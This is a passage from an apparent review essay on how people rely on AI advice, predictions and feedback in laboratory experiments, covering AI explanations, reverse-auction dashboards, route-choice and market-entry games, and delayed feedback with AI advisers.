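The additions made people accept more advice, both correct and wrong. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice was about 12 points with the overall verdict alone and 13 with both additions, so people hardly improved at telling good advice from bad. They made more correct decisions mainly because they followed the AI more often and three quarters of its advice was correct. By the usual scheme, the additions increased over-reliance. But always copying the AI would have made people right 75% of the time, so by the same figures every group followed it too rarely.

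The separate verdicts made people more likely to accept the advice only when the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants could not have known this, and agreement between two assessments is often a good sign. They also received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to look for the AI's errors.

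Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern among 320 people who predicted either students' results or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Adding a neutrally worded explanation to the AI's prediction made participants follow the AI more often but did not measurably change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Explanations written to be persuasive did not improve accuracy either.

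Explanations can work better when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment in which 80 students answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers accepted 63% of the correct ones and correctly answered 28% of the questions the AI got wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89% and 48%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations gave no such advantage. This may be because students can check a written argument against a written question more easily than against a pattern of shapes, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, and each had only 20 students per condition.

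With a shared forecast in a congestion game, an explanation that persuaded more people to follow the screen could lower the crowd's average payoff.

### Bidding against a computer

People can also lose by making too little use of an accurate display. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025) tested this in a reverse auction, where the seller who bids lowest wins and receives the amount of their bid. Selling the item cost each participant 85 coins. The only rival was a computer that drew its bid at random from a normal distribution. The distribution differed between rounds but did not depend on what the participant did, so participants did not need to guess how anyone else would reason.

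A seller's expected profit is

(bid − 85) × chance that the rival bids higher.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the rival's bids have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98% | 5 | 4.9 |
| 95 | 93% | 10 | 9.3 |
| 105 | 69% | 20 | 13.8 |
| 115 | 31% | 30 | 9.3 |

A bid of 105 is almost exactly the best. A bid of 95 wins much more often but earns a third less on average.

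In the first experiment, 704 people each played 20 rounds with one of three charts. One chart showed the chance of winning for each bid, similar to the dashboards advertising platforms give bidders. To use it well, participants had to multiply each chance by the profit they would make if they won. The second showed curves of expected payoff for sellers with costs of 50, 75 and 100. The third was a heatmap of expected payoffs, with costs and bids in steps of 10. Neither payoff chart showed a seller with a cost of 85, so participants had to estimate the best bid from nearby costs.

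People bid better with either payoff chart than with the chart of winning chances, and the difference between the heatmap and the curves was not statistically reliable. Even with the best chart, people earned only about 64% of the optimal payoff. That figure overstates their performance because the researchers left out bids below cost, which made up about 10% of the total. In the illustrative auction, a seller would earn 64% of the maximum by bidding a little over 94. About 80% of bids in the experiment were too low.

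In half the rounds, participants saw only whether they had won and how much they had earned. In the other half, they also saw the cost for which their bid would have been ideal. If that cost was below 85, they had bid too low. In the example auction, a bid of 95 would be ideal for a seller with a cost of about 23. This extra feedback did not reliably improve bidding.

Participants also earned less than Wu and colleagues' baseline, an ideal bidder who sees no chart. An example shows how someone earning 64% of the optimum can fall below that baseline. Suppose the rival's mean bid is 100 in half the rounds and 120 in the rest, again with a standard deviation of 10. An ideal bidder with a chart would bid about 99 and 112 and earn 14.4 on average, which is the optimum. An ideal bidder without a chart would bid 108 every time and earn 12.6, or 87% of the optimum. Someone who bid 95 every time would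 earn 8.4, or 58%.

Many participants behaved like this last bidder. Their bids stayed close to their cost and changed little when the chart changed. Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline also calculated what an ideal bidder could have earned using only what participants' bids revealed about the charts. If participants had read the charts correctly but always bid 10 coins too low, this figure would have been high. It was only slightly above the baseline, so the bids gave little evidence that participants had taken in what the charts showed.

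The comparison is demanding because the ideal bidder without a chart knows in advance which rivals will appear in the experiment, while participants had to learn this as they played. Still, participants had a chart in every round, and the researchers had set the bonuses so that using it perfectly would pay 35% more than the baseline.

In the second experiment, 240 people began with 10 training rounds in which payoffs were certain, so they could check that the chart was accurate. They then played 10 rounds in which they could win or lose by chance, with payoff curves for sellers with other costs. These are the shares of the optimal payoff that they earned, with 95% intervals:

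| Chart during training | Training, certain payoffs | Afterwards, uncertain payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Curve for their own cost | 69% (66 to 72) | 60% (57 to 64) |
| Own-cost curve for 5 rounds, then curves for other costs | 56% (52 to 60), then 71% (67 to 74) | 60% (57 to 64) |
| Curves for other costs | 58% (54 to 62) | 56% (53 to 60) |

In the first experiment, people who had used the same curves without training earned 62% (60 to 65). The training therefore helped some people while payoffs were certain, but the benefit didn't last once payoffs depended on chance again.

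### Whether wanting to win is a mistake

Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline think that many participants bid low because they preferred to be sure of winning. Several participants said so, and some who used the payoff charts reported recognizing the best bid and deliberately bidding less. The benchmark counts only expected money, so giving up money for a better chance of winning always counts as a loss. A real seller might have good reasons to do this, such as keeping a workshop from standing idle. For such a seller, the chart of winning chances might be the most useful of the three.

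The size of the sacrifice is harder to justify. A bid of 95 would be the best in the illustrative auction only if winning were worth 62 coins on top of the 10 coins of profit.

Risk aversion could explain part of the gap. In a standard model, a bidder values a profit of x at x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion. If r is 0.5, a profit of 20 is worth only 1.4 times as much as a profit of 10. In most auction experiments, estimates of r are between 0.3 and 0.7. Bidders in that range would bid between about 98 and 103 in the illustrative auction and earn 84% to 98% of the maximum, far more than 64%.

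Risk also matters less when payoffs add up across rounds. Over 20 rounds like the illustrative one, a seller who always bid 105 would finish ahead of one who always bid 95 about 98 times out of 100.

The training results also suggest that people made mistakes. Even when payoffs were certain and the chart showed the curve for their own cost, participants missed out on about 30% of the optimal payoff. They only had to find the highest point of the curve, and a dislike of risk can't explain choosing another point when there was no risk. Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline suggest that some were inattentive or misunderstood the auction. The group that used curves for other costs throughout earned nearly the same share with certain payoffs (58%) as with uncertain ones (56%), which is hard to explain if uncertainty was the main problem. But the group that switched charts during training earned much less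 once payoffs became uncertain, so the evidence is mixed.

A platform that wants to infer sellers' costs from their bids has to account for low bids, whatever causes them. If it assumed everyone maximized expected profit, it would infer from a bid of 95 in the illustrative auction that the seller's cost was about 23, when it was 85, and might award the sale to the wrong seller. When Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline used a model that allowed for both mistakes and risk aversion, the average squared error of the inferred costs fell to roughly a tenth. They take no position on whether the model describes how people think.

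To tell whether a bid reflects a mistake or a different goal, researchers could show people the trade-off, for example a 93% chance of earning 10 coins against a 69% chance of earning 20, and ask which they prefer. They could then score each person's bids against that preference. A bid of 95 would be a mistake for someone who chose the 69% chance, but not for someone who chose the 93% chance.

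## Whether seeing the full outcome afterwards improves later choices

A prediction that is always wrong in the same way can be as useful as a correct one, provided people find out how it is wrong. In this invented example, a screen predicts what two districts will pay. It overstates district A by 8 points every time and gets B right:

| Round | A, predicted | A, paid | B, predicted and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
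| 1 | 30 | 22 | 26 |
| 2 | 35 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | 31 | 23 | 25 |

The displayed prediction is higher for A in every round, and someone who always chooses A earns 72 points. A person with full feedback also chooses A in round 1, but then sees that A earned 8 points less than predicted and that B matched its prediction. This person then subtracts 8 from A's predictions, chooses A in round 2 and B in round 3, and earns 74 points in total, with round 1 the only wrong choice.

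With own-result feedback, the same person would learn that A paid 22 instead of the predicted 30, but not what B paid. They couldn't tell whether the prediction was too high only for A or for both districts. Anyone who assumed it was too high for both would subtract 8 from each and still go to A in round 3.

But full feedback also gives people more ways to make mistakes. Someone who always chose whichever option earned more points in the last round would choose A, then B, then A, and earn 69 points, less than if they had blindly followed the displayed predictions. Someone who stopped following the predictions after round 1 and stayed at B would earn 71.

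Real misses also vary by chance, which makes a constant error harder to spot. Suppose each miss is a constant b plus a random part with variance s². A person who takes the forecast as it stands has an average squared error of b² + s². A person who corrects it by the average of the last k misses has an average squared error of

s² + s²/k,

because that average contains some luck too. Correcting the forecast therefore helps only if k is greater than s²/b². If the constant part is 8 and the random part has a standard deviation of 4, one round is enough. If the constant part is 2 and the standard deviation is 8, it takes more than 16 rounds, and a correction based on a single miss nearly doubles the squared error, from 68 to 128.

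Luck can also make people drop a good rule. Suppose a driver finds a passenger 70% of the time in one district and 60% of the time in another. On 18% of days, the driver would find a passenger in the worse district but not in the better one, and full feedback shows the driver each of these days. In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, a single miss led many people to move away from the central bank's inflation forecast.

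### When everyone learns the same lesson

When everyone sees the same forecast, the constant part of its error may come from how people respond to it, so that part can disappear once they correct for it. In the two-location game, suppose the screen shows a forecast of 10% at A every day. If 40% of people follow it and the rest keep to their habits, 46% end up at A. Full feedback then shows everyone that A paid 26.2 and B paid 47.6.

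| What the followers do next day | Share at A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All return to A | 0.46 | 26.2 | 47.6 | 37.8 |
| Half switch to B | 0.26 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.7 |
| All switch to B | 0.06 | 38.2 | 23.6 | 24.5 |

If they all switch, the new feedback shows A ahead by almost 15 points, and they may all switch back. Each of them has read the feedback correctly, but it reflects choices that the others are no longer making.

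### Two roads and 200 rounds

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) tested whether real groups swing like this. In each session, 18 people, mostly students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. When n of them took the side road, its travel time was 12 + 3n and the main road's was 6 + 2(18 − n). Each driver earned 40 points minus their travel time. With 6 drivers on the side road, both roads took 30 and everyone earned 10. The drivers did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if equal numbers used each road.

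In six sessions, drivers saw only their own travel time after each round. In six others, they also saw the time on the road they had not taken.

| | Own time only | Both times |
|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation from round to round | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Drivers who changed road, per round | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Points per driver, per round (calculated) | 9.1 | 9.2 |

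The average split was almost exactly right with either kind of feedback, but the split kept fluctuating until the end. Selten and colleagues found that seeing both travel times reduced the fluctuations and raised payoffs, both by statistically significant amounts. They do not report average payoffs, but these can be calculated from the formula for the group's total payoff in a round, 66n − 5n² − 36. Seeing both times raised the average payoff by about 0.13 points per driver per round, or 1.4%. This was about a seventh of what the group lost by not holding a steady split of 12 and 6.

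The drivers who saw only their own time probably changed roads more often because changing was their only way to check the other road. In every session, drivers who changed more often earned fewer points, but changing may not have been the cause, because drivers with bad results had more reason to change.

About 44% of drivers tended to leave a road after a bad result. Another 14% tended to leave after a good one, which makes sense if they expected others to arrive. Drivers' average reaction to a bad round was the same whether or not they saw the other road's time. In another two-road experiment, *Contrarians do better* (Meneguzzer, 2019) found that people who reacted in the less obvious way had an advantage. That advantage would shrink if many people copied them.

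Traffic also kept fluctuating in more recent groups that were shown every travel time. Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, had 312 students in Tianjin choose routes in eight different networks, usually for 75 to 110 rounds. One network used the same two formulas as the 2007 experiment, with groups of 16. The number on the side road had a standard deviation of 1.95, about what would result if each person chose at random with fixed odds every round. In a network where delays grew faster than traffic, such fluctuations raised average travel times. The smallest route carried close to the equilibrium number of drivers on average, but its average travel time was 78 instead of 70.

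Qi and colleagues had no group with less feedback, so we can't tell whether the swings would have been larger in such a group. Choices were also volatile in *Experimental analysis of day-to-day route choice dynamics in a three-link network* (Meneguzzer, 2012), where 30 people chose routes for 50 rounds and saw only the times on their own routes. Their choices occasionally reached the equilibrium but didn't stay there.

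None of these screens showed a forecast. The experiments therefore test whether it helps people to know how the other road would have turned out, but not whether they learn how a forecast tends to be wrong.

### What the rejected option would have paid

A forgone payoff is what a person would have earned from an option they did not choose. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, varied whether people saw their forgone payoffs. In each of nine sessions, six people decided 100 times whether to enter a market. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid each entrant $10.20 if one person entered, $8.20 if two did and $6.20 if three did, so two people should enter and four should stay out.

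In three sessions, players saw only their own payoffs and did not know they were in a game with others. In three more, they knew the payoff rule and saw after each round how many people had entered and what both options had paid. In the last three, they also saw each other player's choice.

| | Own payoff | Total entrants and both payoffs | Each player's choice as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, all rounds | $7.82 | $7.60 | $7.75 |
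| Average payoff, last 50 rounds | $7.91 | $7.68 | $7.89 |
| Sessions with exactly two entrants in each of the last ten rounds | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Players who saw forgone payoffs entered more readily when entering would have paid well in the rounds they sat out, while what they had earned as entrants had no clear effect. But over all 100 rounds, they earned significantly less than the players who saw only their own payoffs, and every group averaged less than the $8 that each player could have earned by never entering.

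The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the players who saw both payoffs also knew the payoff rule. Knowing that a lone entrant would earn $10.20 may have tempted too many of them to enter. With three sessions of each type, one unusual group could also move the averages a lot.

Seeing each player's choices made more difference than seeing only the totals, because it reduced strategic uncertainty that the totals had left largely in place. In one of these sessions, three players competed for the two profitable places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 over one stretch of ten rounds. One of them eventually gave up, and from round 54 on the same two players entered every time. The totals would have shown that player only that three people were entering and that somebody should leave. Seeing the same two others enter every round gives a player good reason to be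 the one who leaves.

A driver app couldn't easily name the people heading for the station, and with hundreds of drivers, a list of names wouldn't help much anyway. But it might be able to show how many of yesterday's drivers go there every day regardless of the forecast, which would serve a similar purpose.

There is little evidence on whether showing people their forgone payoffs improves later bids in auctions that display a prediction. Extra feedback did not reliably improve bids in Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline's auction, but that feedback did not tell sellers how many coins a better bid could have earned.

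### How many rounds it takes

*Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports that telling everyone about past congestion did harm at first but helped later. The details that Noussair and Qiao (2025) give in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* suggest that 40 rounds were only just enough to show this. In the experiment, 48 groups of six people chose between two roads. The ideal split was four on one road and two on the other, which cost everyone 4 points. Uninformed drivers saw only their own payoffs, which included a random part, so they couldn't work out exactly how many others had taken each road.

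Each group played 40 rounds with nobody informed, 40 with half of the drivers informed and 40 with everyone informed, in varying order. These are the shares of rounds with the ideal split in the first block that each group played, calculated from the published probabilities:

| | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 31% | 33% |
| Half informed | 36% | 40% |
| Everyone informed | 26% | 55% |

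This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that groups learn from full feedback. But the early losses offset most of the later gains, so over all 40 rounds of this first block, the average cost was 4.59 when nobody was informed and 4.55 when everyone was. If all six drivers had picked the larger road at random two thirds of the time, it would have been 4.67.

Some of what groups learn from the feedback may last after it stops. Groups that first played 80 rounds with information had an average cost of 4.38 when they then played without it, significantly less than groups that started without it. Practice alone may explain the difference, although groups with information improved much less between their first and last blocks.

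Noussair and Qiao fitted several models of learning to these choices. In the best-fitting ones, people recall at most two or three past rounds, picked at random, and choose the road that did better in them. Such small samples make learning very noisy. In the earlier example, a driver finds a passenger 70% of the time in one district and 60% in the other. A driver who recalled two random days for each district, and flipped a coin if the districts tied, would choose the worse one 42% of the time. With 20 days for each, this would fall to about 25%, and with 100 days to about 7%. An app could make users less dependent on memory by displaying the average outcome over many days instead of only yesterday's.

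Such averages would help less if everybody saw them. In simulations with two learning models, a driver never gained from information about past congestion when at least three of the other five drivers had it too. The group as a whole did gain in the late rounds of the experiment, so these models don't capture everything, but a single driver might still have done as well without looking at the information. In *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information*, people chose when to depart, and the experimenters varied how much people saw about past departures. Travel costs were close to the predicted ones with every level of information.

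Outside the laboratory, information about past travel times seems to help people whose choices hardly affect the traffic. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), participants chose between two real routes on each of five trips over several days. Showing them this information made their choices 10% more rational on average. Most other drivers on those roads presumably did not see it, so it stayed accurate after participants acted on it. While participants had little experience of the routes, knowing the expected travel time helped them more than knowing how much it varied, but later there was no significant difference between the two.

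Past outcomes are also a poor guide if conditions change before people have seen enough outcomes to learn from. By the formula above, a forecast's constant error has to last for more than s²/b² rounds before correcting for it helps. In Zhang and colleagues' taxi game, where full feedback helped level-2 drivers anticipate the others, the same district was a best response in all 15 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins point out that earlier market-entry experiments either kept changing the number of entrants the market could support or stopped after 20 rounds, and that players did not settle into an equilibrium in any of them. These experiments also differed in other ways, so they are only weak evidence that the changes prevented people from learning. A direct test would give some groups a forecast that always overstates the same option, and others a forecast whose error changes direction every few rounds.

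### When the result comes late

Feedback is also harder to use when one result follows many decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval battle game. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another how many should attack, and then the player decided. Each game ended with a single score, so after six games a player had six scores from which to judge up to 84 recommendations.

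The advice was imperfect, and players could do better by overriding some of it. Scores were highest when players sent out defenders late and a few at a time, while the timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, the 26 players in the analysis often kept their approach to defense and attacked later the next time. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. After very bad scores, players also moved towards more cautious strategies.

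The evidence for misplaced blame is weak, because the researchers inferred it from what players did next. They asked players after each game whether either adviser had been wrong, but did not analyze the answers. They also identified the best strategy from the scores of the games people played, so a better one may exist.

Their main statistical test of the change in timing was also meant to show that players who attacked early changed their timing more often after bad games. But its coefficients exactly match the total numbers of games in each category, including games after which players kept their timing. Among players who kept the same defense, early attackers had 11 bad games and 4 good ones, and late attackers had 2 bad and 10 good. The test therefore shows instead that early attacks went with bad scores. Attacking later after a bad game may then have been reasonable, although some games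 were harder than others, which could also explain the pattern.

Half of the players saw a confidence score with each recommendation. Comparing them with the other half could have shown whether seeing the advisers' uncertainty helps people decide which adviser to doubt after a loss. But Parakh and Feigh pooled the two groups of 13 and reported no result for the display.

The study also can't show how much the delay mattered, because all players got their results the same way and could see a running score throughout each game. A comparison would need a second group that learned after each decision how much damage that decision had caused or prevented. Parakh and Feigh suggest displays that highlight each decision's contribution. In this game, the software could estimate that contribution by replaying a battle with one decision changed. For a shared forecast, the software would also have to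 estimate how everyone else would have reacted.
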